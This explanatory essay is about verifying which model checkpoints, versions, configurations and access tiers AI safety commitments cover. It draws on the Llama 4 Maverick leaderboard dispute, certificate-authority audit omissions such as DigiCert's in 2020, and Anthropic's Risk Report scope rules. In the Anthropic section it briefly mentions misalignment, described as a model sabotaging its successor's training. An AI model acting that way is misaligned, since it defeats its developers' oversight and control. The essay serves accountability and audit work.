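# Attesting which model weights, versions and access tiers a developer's safety commitments cover

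## What a safety commitment covers and what proof of coverage requires

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about the safety of its models, such as a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, or block certain uses of it. The law in some places now requires such statements. The developer usually attaches the commitment to a product name, but it holds and runs a changing collection of files, settings and filters. The scope of a commitment is the list or rule that connects the name to that collection by specifying which models, versions, users, places and dates the promise covers.

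Companies set out most of their voluntary safety commitments in frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. All twelve companies commit to deployment safeguards, which are measures against misuse by the model's users. Eleven commit to securing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies those files has the model. Nine describe when or how often they will run evaluations, which test for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Nine also set conditions for halting deployment if a model has a dangerous ability before the safeguards are in place. Some of the companies have replaced their policies since METR's comparison.

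An outsider can't hold a company to its safety commitments without knowing which model files and which service they cover. A dispute over a leaderboard in April 2025 was about this same uncertainty, though much less was at stake.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and offered its weights for download the same day. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised the model's performance for its cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to score and rank the models. Maverick's entry ranked second, but it was the experimental chat version, a different model from the one Meta offered for download.

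The entry's full identifier was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". When users began to question the result, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and a statement. In the statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version, which Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* identifies as "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

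The drop from 2nd to 32nd probably overstates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that leaderboard scores often differ only marginally, and the experimental entry itself fell to fifth when LMArena corrected for answer length and formatting. Meta had also described the variant in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to a Verge report kept in the AI Incident Database, and a spokesperson told The Verge that Meta experiments "with all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental, but objects that Meta did not say the result did not apply to the free download.

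The site's rules did not prevent this. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, had limited the public ranking to models that third parties could access through open weights, a programming interface (API) or a public service. Checking that the ranked model and the available one are the same is a separate task, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that they matched.

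Outsiders also could not tell whether Meta had trained one Maverick's weights further or changed only the system prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. Testers reported a gap even when they used the system prompt that Meta recommended. This suggests that the weights differed but does not prove it, since Meta could have used another prompt on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave another explanation for the uneven quality across services, saying that the companies hosting the model needed several days to get their installations right.

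### What one model name can stand for

Those competing explanations concern different parts of what "Maverick" means, and a scope list has to keep the parts separate.

A checkpoint is a set of weights saved at one moment of training. Developers release only a few of the checkpoints they produce. Meta published a pretrained Maverick, which learned from raw text and images, and an instruction-tuned one, which Meta trained further to answer users. Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private Meta variants, which the public never saw by name, on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, or 43 including the leaderboard for images.

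A version is a checkpoint released under a fixed identifier. A product name can cover more than one version, and an alias such as "latest" can point to one version today and another next month. Anthropic released two versions under the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so METR lists evaluations of both "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Companies that host other developers' models add their own labels. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8* includes the label "Version: 5", but Meta's identifiers do not include that number.

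The deployment configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes what a user gets, including the system prompt, the classifiers that screen questions and answers, the tools, the sampling settings and the number format. Maverick's published limit is one million tokens (word fragments) of text at once, but Google's hosted service caps it at 524,288, according to Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E*, and one of Amazon's pages listed 128,000. Google's service also runs without Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for screening harmful content, although customers can run it separately and route their traffic through it.

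Changing the number format also changes the weight files. Maverick's 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes in BF16, at two bytes each, and about 400 in FP8, at one byte each. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, is meant to save this space, but it slightly changes the model's behaviour. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey that shares its title with Meta's announcement, notes that Meta ran its reported benchmarks on BF16 models. Google's hosted service offers only FP8. Meta says the FP8 weights maintain quality, and that may well be right, but Google's customers are using different files from those Meta used for its reported benchmarks.

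An access tier is a class of users who get a model with a particular set of safeguards, such as the public, vetted security testers or the developer's own staff. Maverick is only a loose example of tiers. People who download the weights run them with whatever filters they add, while Google's customers get Google's settings. Tiers matter more when a model is available only through its developer's servers, because the developer can then relax the safeguards for some customers but not others.

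The table sets out some of the identifiers under which Maverick has circulated.

| Identifier | Where it appeared | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | LMArena, April 2025 | A chat variant customised for human preference |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct | Hugging Face, a site for downloading models | Instruction-tuned weights in BF16 |
| llama-4-maverick-17b-128e | Google's catalogue, for customers who run the model themselves | Pretrained weights |
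| llama-4-maverick-17b-128e-instruct-maas | Google's hosted service | Instruction-tuned weights in FP8, with Google's limits |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8, "Version: 5" | Microsoft's catalogue | Instruction-tuned weights in FP8, under Microsoft's numbering |

The main promises in a frontier safety policy apply to different things. An evaluation result applies to the checkpoint the developer tested, in the configuration used for the test. A promise to secure weights has to cover every copy of every sensitive checkpoint, including unreleased ones. A promise of safeguards applies to configurations and access tiers. Meta's own policy is among METR's twelve and covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If the Maverick mix-up had happened in a test for one of those dangers, readers would have had a result for a model they could not obtain and none for the model on their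 computers. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a policy that refers only to "Maverick" would not let anyone rule it out.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A file's hash identifies it more reliably than its name does. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's exact bytes. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A file that contains only the word "hello" has a SHA-256 hash that begins 2cf24dba. Changing the word to "Hello" changes a single bit of the file in the usual encoding, but the new hash begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice equal hashes mean identical files.

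Anyone who had the hash of the weights behind the LMArena entry could have compared it with the hash of the download and seen in minutes whether the files were the same. Leaderboard scores cannot show this. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, and received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but it also means that a modest difference in score is not evidence that the weights differ. Equal scores would be no better as evidence that the weights match.

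Comparing hashes shows whether files are identical, but not how much they differ. Converting Maverick from BF16 to FP8 changes its hash, and so would training it to drop its refusals, but the new hash wouldn't reveal which change was made. A hash is also of little direct use to someone who reaches a model through a website, because the file stays on the company's computers.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file. The developer keeps a private signing key, publishes a matching public key, and signs a file by combining the private key with the file's hash. Anyone can then check the signature against the file and the public key. The check fails if a single bit of the file has changed or if someone made the signature with another key. Whoever holds the private key can approve a release, so a developer that loses control of it can no longer rely on its own signatures.

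An attestation is a signed claim. The signer may be a person, an auditor or a chip. A useful attestation about Maverick might have stated that, on 5 April 2025, the weights with a particular hash produced the answers that LMArena's users voted on. The signature would protect the wording and identify the signer, but it would not show that the claim was true, since a key can sign a false claim just as easily.

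### Four questions about coverage

To judge whether a commitment covers a model someone is using, one must know whether the list of covered models is complete, whether the model being served is the one listed, what date this information applies to, and which safeguards the model is served with.

Completeness comes first because the other answers apply only to what is on the list. Gaps need not be random. Suppose a developer tests N variants and variant k receives a measured score s_k, which reflects its quality plus some luck. If the developer publishes only the best result, then for two or more comparable variants

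E[max(s_1, …, s_N)] > E[s_k],

so the published score will on average flatter the model. Singh and colleagues make this argument about LMArena, where developers could test variants privately and release a favourite. LMArena disputes the size of the effect, which it puts at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and shrinking as new votes come in, and it insists that every developer had the same right to test. Both sides have a stake: several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The inequality itself is not in dispute, and in safety testing it works in the other direction. A developer free to choose which checkpoint to report on could report the one that looked least dangerous. Auditors of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, have long had to deal with lists that leave something out.

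With Maverick, the served model was not the listed one. Such a mismatch can occur without any intent to mislead, when a model is converted to another format or a host installs it incorrectly.

A list of models needs a coverage date, the date as of which it describes them, because it can become outdated. An inventory of Maverick services that was accurate on 5 April 2025 would have been incomplete by 29 April, when Google released its hosted version. Readers also need some way to learn what has changed since the coverage date.

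Proof of coverage must address safeguards separately from weights because the same weights can run with or without them. Google says its Maverick service omits Llama Guard, "unlike earlier Llama versions". A customer who switched from an older Llama version and checked only that the weights were genuine would miss the change.

### Assertion, opinion and proof

Answers to these questions can rest on the developer's word, on an auditor's judgement, or on a calculation that anyone can repeat.

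LMArena's later rules rely mostly on the developer's own statement. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the text of 30 April 2026, lets a developer have a model ranked shortly before its public release if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate the public model. Arena also marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough votes on the released version. This improves on 2025 because a developer now has to make a specific statement that others could show to be false. However, the statement is still an assertion, since the rules name no technical test for identity. They also let the developer choose a system prompt for public models, so identical weights could still behave differently elsewhere.

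Most of what developers publish about safety consists of system cards, risk reports and similar documents. Samadi (2026) observes in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that these "do not verify model safety by themselves".

An outside auditor examines the developer's claim, looks at evidence the public cannot see, and publishes an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for this kind of verification of developers' safety and security claims, modelled on industries where outside reviewers already see confidential material. One early example in AI is METR's review, published in March 2026, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The value of an opinion depends on the auditor's skill and independence and on how much the developer let the auditor see. An auditor who is given a list of models and checks each one learns little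 about models missing from the list. Checks inside companies are also limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero for the involvement of internal audit in their safety policies.

Technical proof does not depend on the developer's word or an auditor's judgement. Anyone who has a file and a published hash can check whether they match, and everyone who checks will get the same answer. People relying on the proof only have to trust that the hash function is sound, that the public key belongs to the developer, and, where a chip makes the attestation, that its manufacturer built it properly.

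Some parts of a commitment's coverage are easier to prove than others. Proof works well for showing that a served model is the listed one, at least where the user holds the weights or trustworthy hardware reports on them. A signed timestamp can establish a date. Safeguards are harder to prove, because a hash can identify a classifier's files without showing that every request passes through the classifier. The hardest thing to prove is that the list is complete. A calculation can confirm that a given checkpoint is on the list, but it can't reveal one that the developer left off. Someone has to search the company's storage, training records and servers for missing checkpoints, and outsiders have to trust that person's opinion.

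## Certificate authority audits and the DigiCert omission of 2020

Browser makers require certificate authorities (CAs), which vouch for the identity of websites, to be audited every year. Each audit report must now list the SHA-256 hash of every CA certificate it covers. The browser makers also keep a public register of these certificates, so anyone can check a report against it. In July 2020 an outsider's list of inconsistent audits led DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, to discover that it had left six certificates out of an audit report. DigiCert estimated that about 50,000 of its customers' certificates depended on those six, and promised to revoke them within days.

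### Root certificates, subordinate certificates and private keys

A website's certificate links the site's domain name to a public key, and a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate with its own private key. To determine which signatures to accept, a browser or operating system comes with a root store, a list of root certificates that it trusts. CAs sign their own root certificates, so no higher authority vouches for them. Firefox's root store contained 138 root certificates in July 2020, according to Sophos' *Digicert revokes a raft of web security certificates* (2020).

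CAs normally reserve the root's private key for signing subordinate certificates, also called intermediate certificates, each of which authorizes another key to issue certificates. When someone visits a website, the server sends the site's certificate and usually the subordinate certificate above it. The browser checks that the subordinate's key signed the site's certificate, that the root's key signed the subordinate certificate, and that the root is on its list of trusted roots. Sophos explains that this arrangement lets a CA's offices or business partners sign certificates without having the root's private key. If one of them makes a serious mistake, the CA can revoke a single subordinate certificate and leave the root in place.

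Until then, a subordinate is almost as powerful as a root. Unless its certificate contains technical limits, whoever controls its private key can issue a certificate that browsers will accept for any website, even one that has never dealt with the CA. One neglected subordinate is therefore a risk to all web users.

Certificate authorities create their most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure carried out in front of witnesses. The key is normally generated inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally, so staff can use the key without being able to read it. The witnesses matter because copying a key leaves no trace in it. An auditor who arrives a year later can inspect the device and the logs, but can't tell from the key whether someone copied it on the first day. The same problem affects the keys AI developers use to sign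 model files.

Audits must also cover sites that store backup keys, even if nobody has accessed the backups for years. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements*, the Firefox maker's guidance on audit reports, treats a site as a facility if it hosts an active hardware security module (HSM) with CA private keys or stores a deactivated and encrypted copy of a CA private key.

### What browser makers require of an audit

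Browser makers rely on auditors to inspect CAs. Mozilla describes audits as one of its primary mechanisms for ensuring that CAs operate securely and follow its policies. It accepts two kinds of audit. Accountants licensed under a programme of CPA Canada, the Canadian accounting body, carry out WebTrust audits, and accredited assessment firms audit against criteria published by ETSI, a European standards organisation. Either way, the auditor must be independent of the CA and bound by law, government regulation or a professional code. Auditors must also carry at least one million US dollars in liability insurance, except for government bodies that audit internally.

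Each audit covers a period of up to a year, and the next period must begin where the last one ended. These audits must continue from the time the CA generates the key pair until Mozilla's root store no longer trusts the certificate. A CA can use a point-in-time audit, which covers a single day, to show that it has corrected an earlier problem, but that does not replace the audit of the whole period.

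WebTrust also does not allow an auditor who can't visit a data centre to exclude that site and give a clean opinion on everything else. The auditor may be able to inspect the site by video or direct another firm's work there. Otherwise, the auditor must explain the gap and either modify the opinion or, in the worst case, decline to give one.

A certificate authority (CA) usually needs several audits. The standard audit covers its general operations, and another covers network security. A third tests the CA against the Baseline Requirements, the rules for TLS certificates that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. Further audits cover code signing, secure email (S/MIME) and extended validation (EV), in which the CA checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a website. Each kind of audit has its own list of certificates,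 and a certificate can appear on one list but be missing from another.

### Scope rules in the Common CA Database

Several root store operators jointly run the Common CA Database (CCADB), the public register of CA certificates. Version 2.0 of the CCADB policy, which took effect on 15 July 2025, specifies what CAs must enter in the register and what their audit reports must contain (CCADB, 2025).

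A CA must first disclose a new subordinate certificate by entering it in the register within seven calendar days of issuing it, and before the subordinate begins issuing publicly trusted certificates. If the CA later revokes the subordinate certificate, it must record the revocation within seven days. The same duty applies to cross-certificates, in which one CA signs another's existing key.

The certificate must then appear in the CA's annual audit report, starting with the report for the period in which the CA issued it. A subordinate issued on 1 January 2025, at the start of a calendar-year audit period, may not appear in a published report until 2 April 2026. For those fifteen months, the register is the only systematic public record that the subordinate exists.

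A certificate authority (CA) must keep a certificate on the list in its audit reports until the certificate has appeared in at least one report after the CA revoked it, after it expired, or after the CA destroyed its key. Otherwise, a CA could remove a certificate on the day it revoked it and keep problems from the certificate's final months out of the audit. Destruction counts only if a qualified auditor observed and reported it, since the CA might otherwise declare a key destroyed and still have a copy.

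The policy sets out fourteen items that a report must contain. They include:

- the SHA-256 fingerprint of each root and subordinate certificate in scope;
- the physical locations that the auditor did and did not audit;
- the first and last day of the audit period, which is different from the time the auditor spent on site;
- the audit standards and the CA's own policy documents, with their version numbers;
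- the incidents that occurred or remained open during the period.

The CA must publish the report within 92 calendar days of the end of the audit period or supply an auditor's letter explaining the delay. The database warns root store operators if an audit period does not directly follow the previous one.

Finally, a program called Audit Letter Validation (ALV) compares the report with the register. The fingerprints must be in searchable text rather than an image, and in capital letters without spaces, colons or line breaks. ALV accepts only certain date formats, so "May 7, 2016" passes but "May 7th, 2016" does not. These requirements are fussy, but they let a computer check a long list that a person would probably only skim.

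The comparison itself is simple. For an audit of type t, let C_t be the set of trusted CA certificates that can issue certificates of that type, and let L_t be the set listed in the audit report. The omissions are

M_t = C_t \ L_t,

meaning everything in the first set that is not in the second. The hard part is to draw up C_t without depending on the CA's own view of which certificates matter. CCADB's *Information for Auditors* recommends that auditors download the complete public file, filter it by the CA's name, and then keep the rows in which a column such as "TLS Capable" is true. A CA may tell its auditor that a subordinate has never issued a certain type of certificate and never will, but CCADB calls this irrelevant if the subordinate is technically capable of it. CCADB also gives a practical reason for starting from the public file: lists supplied by CAs have often left out a certificate.

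### The scope list in a 2026 audit report

Starfield Technologies' *WebTrust for Certification Authorities Report* shows what these rules produce. Starfield is a subsidiary of the domain-name company GoDaddy. The report covers 1 January to 31 December 2025, and Starfield's auditor, Schellman & Company, signed it on 24 February 2026, 55 days after the period ended. It names two locations, in Phoenix, Arizona, and Ashburn, Virginia, and lists the certificates in an appendix.

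The appendix lists eleven root certificates and ten cross-signed ones, then those that issue certificates to customers. A few entries show why the fingerprints are necessary.

| Kind | Signed by | Name on the certificate | Fingerprint begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Itself | Go Daddy Root Certificate Authority - G2 | 45140B32 |
| Cross-signed | Go Daddy Class 2 Certification Authority | Go Daddy Root Certificate Authority - G2 | 3A2FBE92 |
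| Cross-signed | Go Daddy Class 2 Certification Authority | Go Daddy Root Certificate Authority - G2 | 9BF58967 |
| Issuing | Go Daddy Root Certificate Authority - G2 | Go Daddy Secure Certificate Authority - G2 | 973A4127 |

Three different certificates are named "Go Daddy Root Certificate Authority - G2", and two of them have the same signer. If a scope list gave only names, readers could not tell whether the auditor had covered one of them or all three.

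In the first of the report's two parts, Schellman gives its opinion that the assertion of Starfield's management is "fairly stated, in all material respects". In the second, the management sets out that assertion and the controls it is based on. The controls for the CA's keys cover generation, storage, backup, recovery, use, archiving and destruction, as well as the life cycle of the cryptographic hardware. Starfield does not leave copies of its CA keys with a third party, so the examination did not cover controls for that.

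Schellman also found that certain CAs disclosed in Starfield's policy documents were missing from Starfield's public repository. Starfield added them in August 2025. Schellman did not modify its opinion, noting that the certificates were technically constrained and that its own sample tests of certificate issuance had found no deficiencies. It also reported management's statement that these roots had never gone into operation. The episode looks minor, but it shows that CA lists were still incomplete in 2025 and that an auditor sometimes has to accept management's account of how a forgotten certificate was used.

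### DigiCert's six missing subordinates

DigiCert's omission came to light on 2 July 2020, when Rob Stradling, who did not work for the company, posted a link to a list of CAs with inconsistent audits. DigiCert began an internal investigation less than seven hours later. On 6 July it blocked EV issuance from the affected subordinate CAs and filed a public incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker. In that report, *DigiCert*, Bernal (2020) named six subordinate CAs that had issued EV certificates but were not listed in the EV audit. One was called "Secure Site CA", and the others carried the names of DigiCert, its brands GeoTrust and Thawte, and two outside organisations, NCC Group and TERENA.

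DigiCert had signed the affected subordinates between 1 August 2013 and 9 February 2018. The mistake had thus survived more than one yearly audit.

Only DigiCert's EV audit report omitted the six subordinates. Its standard audit report and its Baseline Requirements report listed all of them. DigiCert said it drew the auditor's sample of EV certificates from everything it had issued, whichever subordinate had signed it, so certificates from the six were in the population sampled. Bernal called this a "weird situation" in which the auditor's tests covered the certificates but the report did not list the subordinates that had issued them. Outsiders could see only the report, so they had to rely on DigiCert's account of the sampling.

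DigiCert traced the mistake to how it compiled the list. Staff started from the previous year's list, added newly signed subordinates and removed expired or revoked ones. They left out of the EV report any subordinates that DigiCert did not plan to use for EV certificates. The procedure had no step for adding an omitted subordinate back, even if DigiCert later began issuing EV certificates from it.

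DigiCert's internal policy document described the scope of the EV audit incorrectly, so an employee who followed it would produce an incomplete list. Several people reviewed the document over the years, but they were typically the same people who followed it, and they missed the error.

As a remedy, DigiCert decided to stop compiling its scope lists by hand and instead generate them from the internal database that records every signing by its CAs. For the Baseline Requirements and EV reports, the new tool selects certificates that lead up to a root browsers trust, are marked as CA certificates, and have an "extended key usage" field that permits website certificates, allows any purpose, or is missing. The tool keeps certificates that expired or that DigiCert revoked since the last audit. For each certificate, it records twelve details in a format that ALV can read, including the serial number,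 validity dates, revocation status and SHA-256 fingerprint, but not what DigiCert plans to do with the certificate.

This rule was better as well as faster, because a program applies the same conditions to every record and another person can rerun it and compare the results. The program still depends on a complete database, so DigiCert also checked its scope lists against the CCADB. DigiCert also wanted to feed key ceremony results directly into both databases, because an employee who forgot to enter a new subordinate CA by hand could cause the same problem again.

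### The dispute over revocation

Industry rules gave DigiCert five days, until noon Mountain time on Saturday 11 July, to revoke the affected EV certificates. DigiCert told customers that it would revoke the EV certificates but not the six subordinate certificate authorities, which could keep issuing other kinds of certificates. Customers had to replace their EV certificates with ones from a different chain.

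One participant in the thread called revoking over 50,000 certificates in five days "draconian", thought only a severe security breach could justify it, and proposed two to four weeks for lesser faults such as a mistake in an audit report. Another reported that administrators had been working around the clock, with thousands of servers affected in one community alone. The pandemic made the work harder. No one had shown that DigiCert had misidentified any website owner, so customers were dealing with the consequences of an error in a document that most of them had never seen.

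A defender of the deadline answered that CAs and their customers ought to be able to replace 50,000 certificates quickly, since a real breach would require it. The defender added that, to people who depend on audits, the lack of a proper one is "indistinguishable from a severe security breach". A CA whose subordinate is in perfect order and a CA that is hiding a stolen key can both claim that the audit report merely omitted a line. If browsers accepted that explanation from the first, they would have no principled way to refuse it from the second.

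The second answer is persuasive as a general rule but somewhat overstated for this case. The six subordinate CAs had been through two other audits, including one on the handling of keys, so outsiders had more evidence about them than they would have had after an unexplained silence. But outsiders lacked independent evidence that DigiCert had followed the EV rules when using them. Revoking the certificates did not supply that evidence retrospectively, but it ended reliance on them and made the consequences of an omission serious enough to give other CAs a reason to check their own lists.

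Netcraft, an internet survey company, found 17,200 of the affected certificates in active use, according to *Thousands of shop bank and government websites shut down by EV revocation*, an article reposted on a FreeBSD forum. On Monday 13 July, it found 3,800 sites still using EV certificates from the affected subordinate authorities. DigiCert had already revoked the certificates on more than 2,300 of those sites, so visitors with modern browsers could not reach them.

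In the end Mozilla did not insist on the five-day deadline. Its representative accepted that DigiCert could not revoke everything in time and preferred a well-explained plan to a rushed one. DigiCert delayed revocation for customers whose replacement work the pandemic had disrupted, for one operator of critical infrastructure, and for one organisation protected by a court order until 20 July. Bernal's second *DigiCert* report treated the delay as a separate incident.

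CAs have continued to struggle with the five-day rule. In 2025 Microsoft reported that it had missed the deadline for revoking a set of certificates. While reformatting its policy document, it had added a statement that customers' certificates lacked a certain setting, although they had always contained it. The error was only in the document, but the rule still required Microsoft to revoke the certificates.

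### "Capable of issuing" against "issuing"

A second argument began in the thread when DigiCert thought the matter was nearly finished. A participant pointed to a public list of other DigiCert subordinates that could issue EV certificates but were not in the EV audit, and asked whether DigiCert would revoke those too. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said it would not. In his reading, a subordinate needed an EV audit only if it was actually issuing EV certificates.

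Both sides could cite Mozilla's policy, which required audits for all subordinates "technically capable of issuing server certificates" but listed the EV audit with the condition "if issuing EV certificates". Wayne Thayer had already opened a proposal to fix this problem. He observed that the text, taken literally, let a CA opt a subordinate out of the EV audit by declaring that the subordinate did not issue EV certificates.

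Ryan Sleevi, who often questioned CAs about their incidents, rejected the literal reading. He argued that audit requirements for the Baseline Requirements and secure email had always depended on what a CA was capable of issuing, and he saw no reason to treat EV differently. He said a newcomer might misunderstand the sentence, but DigiCert had years of experience and a record of earlier failures. He warned that if Mozilla enforced only the literal words, it would always be reacting to bad-faith readings of them. He also thought Mozilla had options besides revoking the subordinates or doing nothing, such as demanding a detailed report on DigiCert's controls, requiring new audits, or removing DigiCert's EV status.

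Thayer agreed that plenty of evidence supported the stricter interpretation, but he did not want CAs to be held to unwritten rules. He said that writing a policy without loopholes is hard and "that's Mozilla's burden". He proposed clarifying the requirement before enforcing it.

Mozilla largely agreed with Thayer. Its representative concluded that DigiCert could reasonably have believed it was allowed to leave out subordinates that issued no EV certificates, so Mozilla would not require it to revoke them. Mozilla would change "if issuing" to "if capable of issuing". DigiCert agreed to include every capable subordinate in the audit already under way and ended that audit period on 30 September, a month early. It could not restate its past audits, so the old reports still omitted the non-issuing subordinates. Mozilla planned to close the case around 7 October 2020.

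The original omission violated the policy under either interpretation, because all six subordinate CAs had issued EV certificates. DigiCert had based its list on planned use, which no wording of the policy allowed.

Capability is the better test for an outsider because the evidence is easier to get. Anyone can read a certificate's fields and see which root it leads to, and these largely determine what browsers will accept from it. Proving that a subordinate has never issued a certain kind of certificate requires the CA's complete records, and nobody can prove that it never will. Testing by capability means auditors must also list and examine idle certificates, but this extra work seems modest given that someone who steals an idle key can use it as effectively as one in regular use.

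Some of the old ambiguity remains. CCADB's 2025 policy still requires an EV audit "only if issuing certificates" with the EV identifier, whereas its guidance for auditors applies the capability test to EV as well as the other types. A CA that read only the policy could still make Rowley's argument, though it would be unwise to rely on the looser wording because individual root stores can set stricter rules.

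### IdenTrust and Entrust

Two other CAs had trouble with their lists for different reasons. When ALV became available for subordinate certificates in October 2019, IdenTrust (2019) found that fourteen of its subordinate certificates had been flagged. Some were in only one of its two audit reports, and five were in neither. IdenTrust called the fingerprints missing from its Baseline Requirements report a reporting oversight. It said its auditor had tested those subordinates successfully, and it closed the case itself.

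Sleevi reopened it, pointing out that the public had no way to be sure IdenTrust's account was right and that a corrected list in next year's report would not cover the current year. IdenTrust had also described one of the fourteen as unable to issue website certificates, then conceded that it could. This suggests that outsiders were right to ask for more than an assurance. Thayer gave IdenTrust three options: revoke the certificates, have Mozilla use its own revocation list to block those not meant for websites, or obtain a corrected report from the auditor. IdenTrust chose the corrected report and expected to supply it by 5 November.

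IdenTrust described the five certificates missing from both reports as re-signed copies of certificates that the reports did list. It said the copies were cryptographically identical to the originals but had different serial numbers and therefore different hashes. A strict comparison of fingerprints counts each copy as a separate omission. The distinction matters even when the key is the same, because browsers process certificates, and two certificates for one key can differ in what they permit.

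ALV did not detect Entrust's omission. In *Entrust*, Morton (2025) reported that six root certificates, two from Entrust and four from its AffirmTrust brand, were missing from the company's S/MIME audit report for the period ending 28 February 2024. Entrust had considered them out of scope because it had never used them to issue email certificates or subordinate CA certificates for email. But at least one of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla trusted each root for email, which put it in scope under their policies.

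When Entrust submitted the report in May 2024, ALV returned "AllThumbprintsListed=Pass". Morton noted that the check might not be a valid way to detect missing certificates. Whatever the exact cause, the program had approved L_t although M_t contained six roots. Entrust and its auditor, Deloitte, noticed the gap on 26 February 2025 while reviewing the CCADB together. A week later, a third party using a public page that tracks disclosures raised it independently. The first replacement report had errors in its fingerprints, and the auditor had to correct it along with four other reports. Mozilla issued its final call for comments in the summer of 2025, more than a year after the faulty report.

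DigiCert's remedy would not have been enough for Entrust, which had to add a check of the CCADB to its procedure. A CA's own database records what the CA has signed, but browser makers decide what each root is trusted for and keep those decisions in their own records. A reliable scope list needs both sets of records.

### Why outsiders could find the gaps

Certificates are unusually easy to list and compare. Each is a small file with a fixed fingerprint, and the file contains most of the information needed to tell what the certificate can do. A large CA's audit report may list only a few dozen root and subordinate certificates, even if the CA has issued millions of certificates to websites. An outsider can compare the report with the public register on an ordinary computer, without the CA's permission.

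CAs enter their own certificates in the register, so a dishonest CA could leave one out. But a browser needs a copy of a subordinate certificate before it will accept certificates issued under it, so using an undisclosed subordinate tends to expose it. An AI developer, by contrast, can run an unlisted checkpoint internally without showing it to anyone. An unused certificate is harder to find. In the Starfield case, the auditor discovered that the CAs were missing from the public repository.

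Finding an omission would achieve little if the CA could ignore it. Under CCADB's policy, a root store operator may disable or remove a CA's roots for breaking the rules, or make the CA pay for a new audit, if necessary from a different auditor. A CA whose roots no browser trusts has almost nothing to sell to websites. CCADB does not generally treat a critical audit opinion as sufficient reason for removal, because it wants auditors to report problems honestly. Removal is therefore mostly a last resort, but the threat of it helps to explain why DigiCert blocked EV issuance from the six subordinates within four days of an outsider's post.

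## Anthropic's Risk Reports and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models

Anthropic decides which models its Risk Reports must cover, whereas browser makers decide which certificates an audit report must list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has required Risk Reports since February 2026. A Risk Report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models together as of a particular date, while a system card describes a model at its release. The policy's scope rule is clear about released models but leaves most decisions about unreleased ones to Anthropic, and it does not require a list of access tiers.

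### Which models a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires each Risk Report to cover every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication.

A Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic uses only internally if the company has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only risks from misalignment and automated research and development (R&D) count. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Automated R&D means that models speed up AI progress, so much that other dangers arrive sooner. At a minimum, the rule includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale,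 fully autonomous research.

For a coverage date c, let P_c be the publicly deployed models and I_c the internal ones. Leaving aside that minimum, the models in scope are

S_c = P_c ∪ {m ∈ I_c : r(m) ≫ r*},

where r(m) is Anthropic's judgement of the risk from model m, and r* is the highest risk among models in earlier Risk Reports. An outsider can reconstruct most of P_c from product announcements. Everything else in the formula comes from Anthropic, and the policy puts no number on "significantly".

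Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, had a broader rule. It covered all public models at the time of publication, compared internal models with the public ones, and counted the risk of chemical and biological weapons when deciding whether an internal model was in scope. Under version 3.4, an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens, but no more worrying in other ways, could stay out of the reports until its release. And once a report has covered a powerful internal model, later internal models must significantly exceed that model, rather than the best public one, to be in scope.

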